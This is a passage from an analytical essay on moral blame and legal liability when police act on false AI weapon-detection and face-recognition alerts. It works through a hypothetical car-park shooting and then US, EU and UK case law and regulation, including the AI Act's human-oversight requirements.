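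John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that gaps in responsibility are sometimes welcome. His argument may seem to apply to setting an alert threshold, because every setting puts somebody at risk. It would be unfair to blame someone merely because a carefully chosen setting led to harm. But that person should still have to explain the choice, because otherwise nobody could find out whether it was careful.

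### A phone, an alert and an injured man

Suppose the robot in the car park gives the man's phone a score of 0.87 for "gun". The police chief bought the robot after a sales demonstration, without a field trial. An analyst on the chief's staff later lowered the alert threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 to catch more guns. A reviewer at the vendor has ten seconds and one blurred picture, and approves the alert. The dispatcher sends it out as "man with a gun". An officer arrives, draws a weapon and shouts. The man turns round with the phone in his hand, and the officer shoots him in the arm.

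| Person | What they controlled | What they owe now | When they deserve blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Training and testing | An account of how often the detector mistakes phones for guns, and work to reduce it | If they did not test for this mistake, or hid the results |
| Police chief | Whether to use the robot, and the rules for responding | A public explanation, an apology, and a decision to fix or stop the system | If they adopted it without good evidence that the alerts and checks worked |
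| Analyst | The alert threshold | The reasons for accepting more false alerts | If they did not estimate how many more unarmed people police would confront |
| Reviewer | Approval or rejection | An honest account of what the picture showed | If the picture was clear, or they approved it without looking |
| Dispatcher | The wording and priority of the call | An account of what they knew and passed on | If they could have said that the report came from software, but did not |
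| Officer | Distance, timing and force | An explanation of each decision, including the shot | If they could safely have waited for a better view |

On these facts, the chief deserves substantial blame for relying on a sales demonstration. The reviewer probably deserves little. The officer's blame depends on details the alert cannot establish, such as whether there was cover nearby and how quickly the man turned. The designer may deserve none if the vendor tested the detector well and told the chief about the mistakes it makes.

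If any one of the six had acted differently, the man would probably not have been shot. The designer could have built a detector that gave the phone a lower score, and the analyst could have left the threshold at 0.90. The chief could have required a second look, or the dispatcher could have requested one. The reviewer could have rejected the picture, and the officer could have waited. If people are responsible for an injury whenever it would not have happened without their choice, each of the six is fully responsible, and responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided among them.

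The same test can also give a total responsibility of zero. Suppose the vendor had used two reviewers and sent the alert if either approved it, and both approved it without looking. Each could truthfully say that rejecting it would have changed nothing, because the other's approval was enough. But excusing them both would be absurd, because both failed to do their job.

Blame therefore has to depend on what each person did, knew and could have done, and one person's carelessness does not necessarily reduce another's blame. If investigators discovered that the vendor had hidden its test results, the designer might deserve much more blame, but an officer who fired when it was safe to wait would be no less to blame than before.

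The total blame can also seem too small. If each of the six made only a minor mistake, each deserves only mild blame, even though the man was seriously injured. Punishing one of them severely would be unfair. It would be better to hold the chief and the vendor responsible for an arrangement in which six minor mistakes were enough to cause a shooting.

Compensation, unlike blame, has to add up to a fixed total. If the injury cost the man $300,000, he should receive $300,000, not six times that amount, so somebody must divide the bill. How to divide it is a legal question, and the shares need not match how much each party is to blame.

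Someone can still be harmed without anyone being to blame. Suppose the vendor had published its error rates, the chief had run a careful trial, and the reviewer had reported that the picture was unclear. The officer waits behind a car while an operator speaks to the man through the robot's loudspeaker. The voice startles him, and he trips and breaks his wrist. If everyone took reasonable care, nobody deserves blame for the fall. But the police and the vendor still sent a machine to watch him and an officer to wait for him, so they owe him an explanation and an apology, and probably the cost of treating his wrist.

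## Who is liable in law when police act on a false alert?

Under US law, the man from the car park could sue the officer, the city and the vendor and lose to all three, even though each contributed to his injury. He would probably sue the officer and the city under Section 1983, a federal statute that lets people claim damages when officials violate their constitutional rights. A false alert alone doesn't violate anyone's rights, so he would have to show that the police stopped or arrested him without good enough grounds, or used unreasonable force.

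### How much suspicion police need

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. In *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Jamar Foster*, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court distinguishes three kinds of police encounter (Dougherty, 2026). An officer needs no grounds for a conversation that the other person is free to end. Detaining someone briefly requires reasonable suspicion, meaning specific facts that suggest that particular person is involved in a crime. An arrest requires probable cause, a higher standard that courts often describe as a fair probability that the person has committed a crime.

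Courts avoid putting a percentage on either standard, but the US Supreme Court has said that reasonable suspicion falls considerably short of 51 per cent. In the earlier worked example, 9 per cent of the software's alerts were correct before review and 47 per cent after one good reviewer had checked them. A 47 per cent chance of being correct might well be enough for a brief stop, but 9 per cent is doubtful. Judges will seldom see such figures, because few police forces or vendors have measured them.

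Even a correct alert may not justify a stop, because carrying a gun is often legal. In 2014 a camera operator in Allentown, Pennsylvania, told police that a man at a petrol station had a gun, and officers stopped his car with their weapons drawn. The man, Michael Hicks, had a licence to carry it. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in 2019 that a concealed gun alone did not give the police reasonable suspicion. Courts elsewhere may decide differently, depending largely on state gun law. An alert at a school gives stronger grounds for suspicion, because hardly anyone may bring a gun there.

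The US Supreme Court has also refused to make an exception for anonymous tips about guns. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), a caller told police that a young man in a plaid shirt at a bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers searched him and found it, but the court ruled the search unlawful because the police had no evidence that the caller was reliable. A dispatcher who receives an alert with only the words "man with a gun", and no picture to check, is in much the same position as the police in *J.L.*, unless someone can show that the software is reliable.

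### A drug dog's record

*Florida v. Harris* (2013) is the US Supreme Court's main ruling on how to show such reliability. A police dog called Aldo signalled that he smelled drugs at the door of Clayton Harris's truck. The officer found none of the drugs Aldo had learned to detect, but did find ingredients for making methamphetamine. Florida's highest court required the police to produce records of how often Aldo had been wrong in the field, but the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected this requirement. It held that if a genuine organisation has certified a dog after testing it in controlled conditions, a court may presume that the dog's alert provides probable cause for a search, unless the defendant produces conflicting evidence.

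In places where guns are rare, most of a gun detector's alerts could be false even if it has good test results, as in the worked example. This weakens the argument a vendor could make that such a detector deserves the same presumption.

The court distrusted field records partly because a dog that seems wrong may have smelled drugs that were in the car earlier. That reason does not apply to cameras, because officers who find a phone in the man's hand know the alert was false. A judge who applied *Harris* to a gun detector should give its field record much more weight than Aldo's, and the defendant should be able to see that record.

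### A misread number plate

The closest precedent for a false camera alert is from San Francisco. In March 2009 a police camera took a dark, blurry photograph of the number plate on Denise Green's burgundy Lexus and misread it as that of a stolen grey truck. According to Computerworld's *License reader lawsuit can be heard, appeals court rules*, the officer operating the camera radioed the wrong number to dispatch without checking the plate by eye, and dispatch confirmed that a vehicle with that number was stolen.

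The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, described what followed in *Denise Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014). Sergeant Ja Han Kim stopped Green without checking the plate either. Several officers pointed guns at her, handcuffed her, forced her to her knees and held her for up to 20 minutes. A lower court had ruled for the police without a trial. The appeals court reversed that decision because a jury could reasonably find that the seizure was unlawful, that it amounted to an arrest without probable cause, and that the force was excessive.

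*Green* does not require officers to verify every alert. But the confirmation from dispatch added nothing in that case, because the dispatcher had looked up the same wrong number. Looking at the plate would have exposed the mistake. A reviewer's approval of an alert could also add nothing if the picture is blurred.

The Ninth Circuit went further in *Chinaryan v. City of Los Angeles* (2024). It held that *Green* and an earlier case had clearly established that officers can be liable for a high-risk stop, typically one at gunpoint, based only on reasonable suspicion that a car is stolen. This helps people whom a number-plate camera wrongly flags. It helps the man in the car park less, because an alert about a gun, unlike one about a stolen car, gives officers a particular reason to think the person is dangerous.

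### Gunshot sensors and face recognition

Courts have been fairly receptive to gunshot alerts when police also had other evidence. Jamar Foster was in a parked car in Pittsburgh at about 2 a.m. in September 2019 when ShotSpotter reported five shots nearby. An officer arrived 10 to 15 seconds after the second of two alerts. Foster got out and walked towards a house while his companion reached for things in the car. Officers ordered him back, drew their guns and handcuffed him on the ground. They charged him with drunk driving but not a gun offence. The arrest violated his parole and sent him back to prison for nearly two years, according to TribLive.

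Pennsylvania's Supreme Court upheld the stop by five votes to two in May 2026. Justice Dougherty relied on the alerts, the officer's quick arrival, the absence of anyone else and the pair's evasive behaviour, and accepted that each alone might not be enough. Justice Christine Donohue replied in dissent that the delay before ShotSpotter sends an alert would have given a gunman 40 to 60 seconds to leave, and that the reported address could be off by more than 30 yards.

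*Foster* is weak support for acting on a false alert, because nobody in the case disputed that the shots were real. The court also declined to decide whether an alert is more like an anonymous tip. Wisconsin's Supreme Court had upheld a similar stop in 2022. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW addresses use of ShotSpotter alert in assessing reasonableness of Terry stop* (2022) criticises three of the judges for accepting the manufacturer's accuracy claims without question.

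These rulings also come from stops in which police found evidence of a crime. Harris and Foster challenged their stops because prosecutors wanted to use that evidence. Someone whom officers stop, search and release has no criminal case in which to object, and may not think a lawsuit worthwhile. Judges therefore mostly see alerts that led to evidence, which could make alerts in general look more reliable than they are.

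The clearest ruling for an innocent person came in November 2026. In August 2024, a man had tried to cash a suspicious cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* reports that a detective, Ryan Kilmer, ran the man's picture through face-recognition software and concluded that he was Alain Vizcay Osorio, who had been at work in Nebraska. Kilmer's sworn complaint mentioned only "investigative tools". Police arrested Osorio in Florida in January 2025 and held him for about two weeks.

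Federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to end Osorio's lawsuit. According to ID Tech, Meredith ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime. The judge compared unquestioning trust in face recognition to trusting a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that answers questions at random. Meredith took Osorio's allegations as true for now, and the evidence may yet show that Kilmer did more than rely on the AI's conclusion.

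A state judge in Cleveland, Ohio, reached a similar conclusion in January 2025 in the murder case against Qeyeon Tolbert. Biometric Update's *Judge throws out Clearview facial recognition match in US murder case* reports that the judge likened a face match to an anonymous tip, which cannot by itself provide probable cause. This was a trial judge's decision, so other courts need not follow it.

A witness's identification can change whether an officer is liable for acting on a false alert. Detroit police used face recognition on petrol-station video from a carjacking, then put a photograph of a woman named Woodruff in a lineup, where the victim picked her. Michigan Public (2025) reports that federal judge Judith Levy found Woodruff's arrest and jailing troubling but dismissed her lawsuit against the officer who prepared the warrant, because Woodruff's lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked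 probable cause. The lawyer planned to appeal.

A court may count a lineup as separate evidence even when software chose the suspect in it, although experiments by Argueta and colleagues suggest that this is a mistake. Courts could make the same mistake with gun alerts if they count the judgment of a vendor's reviewer as separate evidence when the software selected the picture being reviewed.

### When officers rely on other people

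US courts let police act on what colleagues tell them, because police could hardly work if every officer had to check every radio message. The main case is *United States v. Hensley* (1985), in which police in Kentucky stopped a man because police in Ohio had circulated a "wanted" flyer about him. The Supreme Court allowed the stop because the Ohio police had reasonable suspicion when they issued the flyer. Without that suspicion, the stop would have been unlawful, but the officers who relied on the flyer might still have had a good defence against a claim for damages.

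When police act on a false alert, a court should ask what the first person who passed it on knew. If the vendor's reviewer had only a dark blur to go on, repeating the reviewer's claim over the radio does not create reasonable suspicion. The officer may still escape liability by having relied on the dispatcher, and the dispatcher never touched the man who was stopped. A stop can therefore be unlawful even when no one person is easy to sue.

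*Hensley* is also less clear about how to treat officers' doubts than their suspicions. At Kenwood, a police officer had helped to cancel the alert before others responded to it. It would be strange if the department could combine its officers' knowledge to justify a stop but ignore one officer's knowledge that the alert had been cancelled.

Software fits this doctrine poorly because it has no grounds of its own for a court to question. Kilmer relied on an earlier case in which an officer had not verified information from an FBI file. According to Diario Judicial, Meredith replied that failing to check the FBI's work is materially different from failing to check the output of AI. The distinction is sensible if the FBI file contained the result of an investigation, but it would be less convincing if someone at the FBI had merely copied down a computer's match.

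Mistakes in police databases raise a similar problem. In 2004, officers in Coffee County, Alabama, arrested Bennie Herring because a neighbouring county's records showed a warrant for him. A clerk soon discovered that a court had withdrawn the warrant five months earlier, but by then the officers had found drugs and a gun. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), the Supreme Court assumed that the arrest was unlawful but ruled five to four that prosecutors could use the evidence, because the error was isolated carelessness.

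Police sometimes benefit from a false alert under this rule, but *Herring* does not give them immunity from lawsuits. It concerns whether a court should exclude evidence, and exclusion does not help an innocent man from whom police took only a phone. The court also suggested that it might rule differently if police had been reckless in maintaining a records system. A force that kept acting on a gun detector's alerts after learning that nearly all of them were false would be harder to excuse than the clerk in Alabama.

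### Does an alert make mistaken force reasonable?

An officer can lawfully use force against someone who turns out to be harmless. Under *Graham v. Connor* (1989), a court asks whether the force was objectively reasonable from the viewpoint of an officer at the scene, without hindsight. It considers how serious the suspected crime was and whether the person posed an immediate threat, resisted, or fled. If a dispatcher has reported a gun and a man turns round quickly with a dark object in his hand, a court may well find that shooting him was a reasonable mistake.

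Some courts used to look only at the moment of danger when judging police force. In *Barnes v. Felix*, an officer near Houston had received a radio alert about a car with unpaid tolls. He stopped the driver, Ashtian Barnes, jumped onto the car when it began to move, and shot him about two seconds later. The lower courts considered only those two seconds. Kagan (2025) wrote for a unanimous Supreme Court that judges must assess the "totality of the circumstances". According to SCOTUSblog, that inquiry has no time limit.

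After *Barnes*, the man in the car park can ask a court to consider the minutes before the shot, including whether the officer knew that the report came from software or had cover from which to watch the man's hands. But the court in *Barnes* did not decide how much it matters if an officer helped to create the danger, for example by rushing towards the man. Earlier events can also help the police, because they include the report of a gun.

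An officer who hears "man with a gun" has a better legal defence than one who hears "the software flagged a possible gun, and the reviewer isn't sure". The less the dispatcher passes on about an alert's weaknesses, the more reasonable the officer's mistake will seem. Courts judge officers by what they knew, which is fair, but only a claim against the department itself could give it a reason to tell officers more.

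### The officer

Even if the man persuades a court that the officer violated his rights, the officer can claim qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they broke a "clearly established" rule. Isaacs and colleagues explain that courts often require an earlier case with nearly identical facts. One court granted immunity after police released a dog on a man who was sitting with his arms raised, because the earlier ruling concerned a man who was lying down.

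Isaacs and colleagues fear that every new robot or analytic feature will give courts another reason to treat a case as new. An officer could argue that *Green* involved number plates, not guns, or a fixed camera, not a moving robot. *Osorio* is a welcome answer to this argument. Kilmer pointed out that no earlier case had forbidden officers to base probable cause solely on face recognition, and Meredith replied that any reasonable officer would have known that doing so was wrong.

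But Kilmer's conduct was allegedly extreme. His department's own policy warned that a match could not establish probable cause without further investigation, Osorio barely resembled the suspect, and the warrant application did not mention face recognition. An officer who has two minutes to respond to a reported gun, and no reason to think the report came from software, is much more likely to get immunity. That may be fair to the officer, but a city normally pays any damages its officers owe, so immunity mainly protects public money at the expense of the man harmed.

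### The city

Under Section 1983, a city has no qualified immunity, but it is not automatically liable for its employees' violations. In *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), the Supreme Court held that a city is liable only if its own policy or custom caused the violation. Inadequate training can count, but only if the city was deliberately indifferent to the danger. The victim usually needs to show a pattern of similar violations, which will be hard for the first person injured after a false robot alert.

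The absence of a rule can help the victim's case. San Francisco had no formal policy requiring an officer to verify a plate reading, according to the ACLU of Northern California's *San Francisco*, and this gave Green an argument against the city as well as Kim. In Florence, the written policy makes it harder to blame the department and easier to blame the detective who ignored it. A police force can therefore protect itself by adopting a good rule. The law should encourage this, provided courts also ask whether anyone followed the rule.

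Two current cases will test how much a city must do to avoid liability. In one, a casino's facial recognition software in Reno mistook Jason Killinger for a banned man. He has settled with the casino, and Biometric Update reports that his lawyers have asked a judge to hold the city liable without a jury trial. The ACLU and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, support him, arguing that officers needed training on what a similarity score means. The score measures how alike two faces look, not the probability that they belong to the same person. A former guard at the casino described up to a dozen false alerts a day with scores of 100 per cent.

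The other case is Angela Lipps's $10 million lawsuit against Fargo and its detective, Lucas Heck. According to Biometric Update's *Police deny legal wrongdoing in arrest prompted by false facial recognition match*, the city acknowledges in its reply that it had no written policy on face recognition and gave no in-house training. The city denies violating her rights, stresses that other agencies ran the search, and says any fault belongs to Lipps or to parties it does not control. The suggestion that Lipps was at fault seems weak, since she was living about 1,200 miles away.

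According to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), Robert Dillon is suing both the Jacksonville Beach police and the sheriff's office in Pinellas County, which supplied the face match. Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest* reports that the sheriff's office blames the police who relied on the match, and points to an agreement requiring them to send officers for training. The agency that runs the software can thus blame the agency that acts on its results, and Fargo has done the reverse.

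### The vendor

The man could also sue the vendor under state law. In a product-liability claim, he would argue that the detector's design was defective or that the vendor failed to warn about the detector's limits. He would first have to persuade the court that the detector is a product, since US courts have not settled whether that term covers software. That would be easier to show for a robot with the detector built in than for software on a city's own cameras. Because the vendor also sells human review, the man could claim separately that its reviewer was careless.

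The vendor's best defence is usually that the dispatcher and officer made the decision. The vendor will argue that they were free to check the alert, and that the officer's shot was the real cause of the injury. But another person's act does not normally excuse a defendant who should have expected it, and a company that sells gun alerts to bring police quickly should expect them to arrive armed.

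Antonyous Henin, the student wounded at Antioch, accuses Omnilert of exaggerating in its marketing. The man would find misrepresentation harder to prove, because a passer-by has probably never read the vendor's brochure. The city has read it, so it would have a better claim that it was misled. In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, settled a case against the weapon-scanner company Evolv over its advertising. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts but paid nothing to people whom the scanners had wrongly flagged.

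A less familiar rule from the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law on civil wrongs, fits better. Under it, someone who carelessly gives false information can be liable if another person reasonably relies on it and physically injures a third person. A false alert is false information that the police rely on. The man would still have to prove carelessness, and the rule would not help people like the Kenwood students if their only harm was fear and humiliation.

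Vendors' warnings to customers complicate all of these claims. Lipps says in her complaint that face-recognition vendors tell police to corroborate matches, according to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*. She uses these warnings as evidence against Heck and has not sued Clearview AI, whose software produced the match. A warning deserves some weight if police can follow it, but much less if the vendor tells them to verify every alert while advertising a response within seconds.

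The contract between vendor and city can then change who pays. An indemnity clause makes one side pay for the other's losses, and a liability cap might limit what the vendor owes the city to a year's fees. The man did not sign the contract, so it can't take away his right to sue. But if the city has promised to cover the vendor's losses, taxpayers could end up paying for a defect they had no way to discover.

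### How the man can lose to all three

| Defendant | What the man has to prove | How the defendant could win |
|---|---|---|
| Officer | The stop or the shot was unreasonable, and earlier cases had made this clear | A dispatcher had reported a gun, and no earlier case was similar enough |
| City | Its policy, custom or deliberate neglect of training caused the violation | It had a sensible rule, or nothing like this had happened before |
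| Vendor | The software was defective or the company careless, and this caused the injury | It had told police to verify alerts, and the officer chose to shoot |

These defences are all arguable, and all of them can succeed in the same case. The reason the officer wins affects the claim against the city. If the court finds that the shot was a reasonable mistake, there was no violation, so the Section 1983 claim against the city over the shot will normally fail too. If the officer wins only because the law was unclear, the man can still pursue the city.

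A defendant who wins an argument about the evidence in a criminal case may still get no compensation. In a Kansas case that involved no machine alert, police arrested Mauricio Cardenas in 2022, and a court later found no probable cause to believe he had committed the crimes. He sued, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas ruled for both the detective, who had claimed immunity, and the city, which had argued that there was no underlying violation.

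A jury might be more sympathetic to the victim, and many defendants settle before they find out. A settlement pays the victim but produces no ruling to clarify the law, so the next officer can again claim that no earlier case was similar.

### A compensation fund for robot injuries

Isaacs and colleagues propose dividing injuries caused by police robots into three types. If police deliberately misuse a robot that works as designed, they should be liable, as if the robot were an officer's agent. The vendor might share liability if it could have foreseen the misuse and built in a lock to prevent it. If a robot malfunctions during a proper task, for instance by running into a bystander, courts might presume that the vendor is at fault unless it shows otherwise. If a robot completes a proper task in an unexpected and harmful way, both the police and the vendor might be liable.

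A false alert does not fit neatly into any of these types. The police gave the robot a proper task, and mistaking a phone for a gun is not quite a malfunction when everyone expects the detector to make such mistakes. The injury also came from an officer, not the robot. Shared liability seems fairest, because the vendor could have made false alerts less frequent and the police could have checked this one.

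Isaacs and colleagues also suggest that police should sometimes be more liable when they use more automation. The usual argument about self-driving cars is that the manufacturer should pay once the driver no longer controls the car. But they point out that much police work requires judging people's intentions, and they know of no evidence that robots do this better than officers. Making police pay when they automate such judgements would give them a reason to supervise closely.

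Their most ambitious proposal is a fund that would pay victims without a lawsuit. They model it on the US programme that uses a tax on vaccines to compensate people for vaccine injuries. Vendors and purchasers of police robots would contribute, and regulators would set each product's contribution according to its features, safeguards and past claims. The fund would cover violations of constitutional rights, such as an unlawful search, as well as physical injuries. Qualified immunity would not apply, because the claim would be against the fund and not an officer.

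The fund would solve the man's biggest problem, since he would not have to prove which defendant was to blame. It could also correct the bad incentive in contracts that penalise a vendor for missing shootings but not for false alerts, if each wrongful gunpoint stop raised the vendor's contribution to the fund.

But someone would have to decide which injuries count. A fund that covered only robot alerts would pay the man in the car park but not the Kenwood students, whose alert came from a fixed camera, although their cases are nearly the same. It would make more sense to cover police action based on any automated alert. The fund should also publish the reasons for its decisions.

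### The European Union

The European Union makes it easier to sue the vendor. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless, and it expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The new rules apply only to products that go on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put them into national law. A patrol robot already in use stays under the 1985 rules, although a substantial later modification, including a major software update, can bring it under the new ones.

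Several of the directive's rules would help the man. If he has a plausible case, a court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results. If the vendor refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the man shows that his claim is likely to be right. The vendor owes him no less if somebody else, such as the officer, also contributed to the injury, and it cannot exclude its liability to him by contract.

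The man would still have to show that the detector was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and a vendor could say that nobody expects a gun detector to be perfect. The vendor might also argue that an alert is just information, which the directive's introductory text says is not a product, although software is. The stronger argument is that the man's complaint is about software that misclassified his phone, not about the content of an article or a digital book. No court has yet settled the point for police alerts.

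The directive also covers only some kinds of harm. Physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm qualify, but loss of liberty, discrimination or invasion of privacy alone does not. A teenager whom police handcuffed at gunpoint could claim against the vendor under the directive only if the experience had caused, for example, a diagnosable condition.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier to prove fault when an AI system's output causes harm, including fault by the system's user. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Claims against the police therefore depend on each country's own law. In Germany, for example, the state generally pays for an official's breach of duty, and the victim does not sue the official personally.

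### The United Kingdom

British law makes it easier to sue the police than US law does. In England and Wales, section 88 of the Police Act 1996 makes the chief constable liable for officers' unlawful conduct in the course of their duties, much as an employer is liable for employees. Damages come from police funds. The victim does not have to show that a policy caused the harm, and officers have no equivalent of qualified immunity. Scotland and Northern Ireland have similar rules.

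An officer who acts on a robot's alert still needs reasonable grounds for an arrest. In *O'Hara v Chief Constable of the Royal Ulster Constabulary* (1996), the House of Lords, then the highest court, held that those grounds must be in the arresting officer's own mind. They can come from a briefing, even one that turns out to be wrong, but an order from a superior is not enough. An alert could count as a briefing if it describes what the camera recorded, but not if it contains only an instruction to arrest the man at the north side of the car park.

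The police also carry more of the burden when they use force by mistake. In 1998 a Sussex police officer shot James Ashley, who was naked and unarmed, during a raid on his home. In *Ashley v Chief Constable of Sussex Police* (2008), the House of Lords held that a mistaken belief in the need for self-defence excuses an officer in a civil case only if the belief was both honest and reasonable, and that the police must prove this. A false gun alert could give an officer grounds for such a belief, as it could under *Graham*. But if the police failed to prove that the mistake was reasonable, the man would win without needing to find an earlier case like his own.

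The chief constable would not automatically be liable for the actions of a reviewer who works for the vendor. To recover from the vendor, the man would have to prove negligence or use the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which imposes liability for defective products but defines a product as goods or electricity. This definition covers a robot with built-in software, but it is uncertain whether it covers gun-detection software that a police force downloads onto its own cameras. The Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law of England and Wales, has been reviewing the Act. The EU's new product liability directive does not apply in Great Britain.

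## What do laws and police rules require of the human overseer?

Liability law mostly determines who pays after an injury, while other laws and police policies try to prevent the injury by requiring a person to oversee the machine. Such a rule helps the man in the car park only if the overseer can stop the process and has the information, time and training to judge the alert. Somebody also has to record the decision so that others can check later whether the overseer did the job.

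The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) has the most detailed requirements. But the European Commission currently holds that weapon-detection software is generally not "high-risk", so those requirements would not usually cover a robot's gun alert.

### What the AI Act asks of an overseer

*Article 14*, the European Commission's online edition of the law, requires the vendor of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. The vendor must also help them stay aware of automation bias, particularly if the system provides information or recommendations. Legislators evidently had in mind machines that only advise as well as those that act.

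Awareness of automation bias is a modest goal, since Green found that even training does not remove the bias. Article 14 does not require anyone to measure how many false alerts reviewers catch. It also requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a vendor could argue that giving a reviewer ten seconds and one picture is proportionate when someone may be about to shoot.

The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the police force its own duties. The force must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. Support could reasonably include enough time for each alert, but the article doesn't mention time. If the force has reason to think the system may endanger people's health, safety or rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend the system and inform the vendor and the regulator. It must also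 report serious incidents immediately, although police may withhold sensitive operational data.

The force must normally keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which may be too short. The Kenwood students sued nearly 13 months after police handcuffed them. By then, a European force that kept logs only for the minimum period could have deleted them. A log of the software's output also doesn't necessarily show what the reviewer saw or why the reviewer approved the alert.

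### Two people for a face match

The AI Act requires at least two people to separately verify a match from software that identifies people at a distance, for instance by their faces, before anyone acts on it. They must have the necessary competence, training and authority. An explanatory passage in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* says that the two people may work for different organisations and that one may be the system's operator. Automatic logs of their checks can be a sufficient record.

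Edakoth and colleagues' volunteers accepted 21 per cent of the most convincing false matches. Two equally accurate reviewers would both accept only about 4 per cent of them if they made their mistakes independently. The real figure would probably be higher, because both would be looking at the same two faces.

Police, border and asylum authorities do not have to follow the two-person check where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. A police force therefore cannot exempt itself just because it is busy, but a legislature can remove the check for police, whose mistakes can lead to an arrest.

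Article 26 still bars police from making a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on identifying them from recorded video. The Detroit settlement contains a similar rule. The Act allows police to use live face recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack.

### Is a gun alert on the high-risk list?

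The Act's list of high-risk uses includes five for police: assessing who may become a victim of crime, detecting lies, evaluating the reliability of evidence, assessing who may offend, and profiling people during investigations. These five do not include detecting guns.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), police systems that detect weapons or gunshots would not generally be high-risk. Neither would software that looks for a fighting stance or a posture suggesting that someone is holding a weapon. According to the Commission, gunshot sensors fall outside the list of high-risk police uses because they detect sounds rather than people.

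The rules are much stricter for emergency-call software than for a police robot's detection software. Software that classifies a passer-by's call about a gun as life-threatening is high-risk, even if a human call-taker makes the final decision, while the software a robot uses to detect the same gun is generally not, although no human has witnessed anything. This difference is hard to justify, because the Commission says the police list mainly addresses systems that are applied directly to people or can materially influence decisions, and at Kenwood an alert about an object led police to handcuff four people.

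But the problem lies mainly in the Act, because its list is exhaustive and the Commission can extend it only through a separate amendment procedure, not through guidelines. According to Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), the guidelines are also not binding, and a final version was expected before the high-risk rules apply. A court could still interpret the list differently.

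#### When an alert becomes a recommendation

A vendor's description of a gun alert could also put it on the high-risk list. That list includes systems that dispatch emergency services or decide which emergency comes first. The draft guidelines include software that warns of an emergency only if its specific purpose is to decide when or where to send help. In one of their examples, wildfire software counts if it sends crews automatically or clearly recommends where staff should go, even though people make the final decision.

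By analogy, an alert such as "possible firearm, north side of the car park" would probably not make a system high-risk, but a recommendation such as "send armed officers" might. Whether the Act's oversight rules apply could therefore depend on whether the machine makes recommendations as well as raising alerts.

This gives vendors a reason to imply the recommendation, for instance with a red banner, instead of stating it. But Mondaq notes that sales materials help determine a product's purpose, so a company that advertised automatic police dispatch would find it hard to deny that purpose in the manual. The European Commission would also treat linked components as one system if together they materially influence a decision about a person. A vendor therefore could not avoid the rules by selling a gun detector and a dispatch tool separately, or simply by adding a human reviewer.

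A patrol robot's software is also usually high-risk if it recognizes faces or infers emotions such as anger. An alert that a man has raised his arms would generally fall outside the high-risk list, but an alert that inferred anger from his face would be on it.

The Act also covers AI that serves as a safety component of certain regulated products. For a patrol robot, this would more naturally mean software that keeps it from hitting people than software that looks for guns. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), 2026 amendments reduced the number of the Act's obligations that apply to machinery.

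### When the rules start to apply

These duties do not yet apply even to face recognition. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The rules for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028.

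This was partly because technical standards were not ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, which covers how vendors manage quality.

A system already on the market on 2 December 2027 generally has to comply only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. But Orrick notes that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A police force that bought a robot with face recognition in early 2027 might therefore use it for more than three years before the oversight rules applied.

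### When is a decision "solely" automated?

The EU's 2016 Law Enforcement Directive, which regulates how police use personal data, might cover gun alerts that the AI Act leaves out. Its Article 11 requires member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them. A law can authorise such decisions only if it provides safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention.

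Article 11 applies whether or not a system is on a list of high-risk systems. Video of an identifiable man is personal data, and having police point guns at him clearly affects him significantly. But the article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so if a reviewer has clicked "approve", police can say that a person made the decision.

The EU Court of Justice considered a similar defence in its 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The agency argued that it only produced the score and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that producing a score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In the situation the court considered, a low score led a bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

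The court wanted to avoid a gap in legal protection. The bank could not explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would not have to explain it if the bank alone had made a decision. An injured person could face the same gap if the officer cannot explain an alert and the vendor says its involvement ended when someone approved it.

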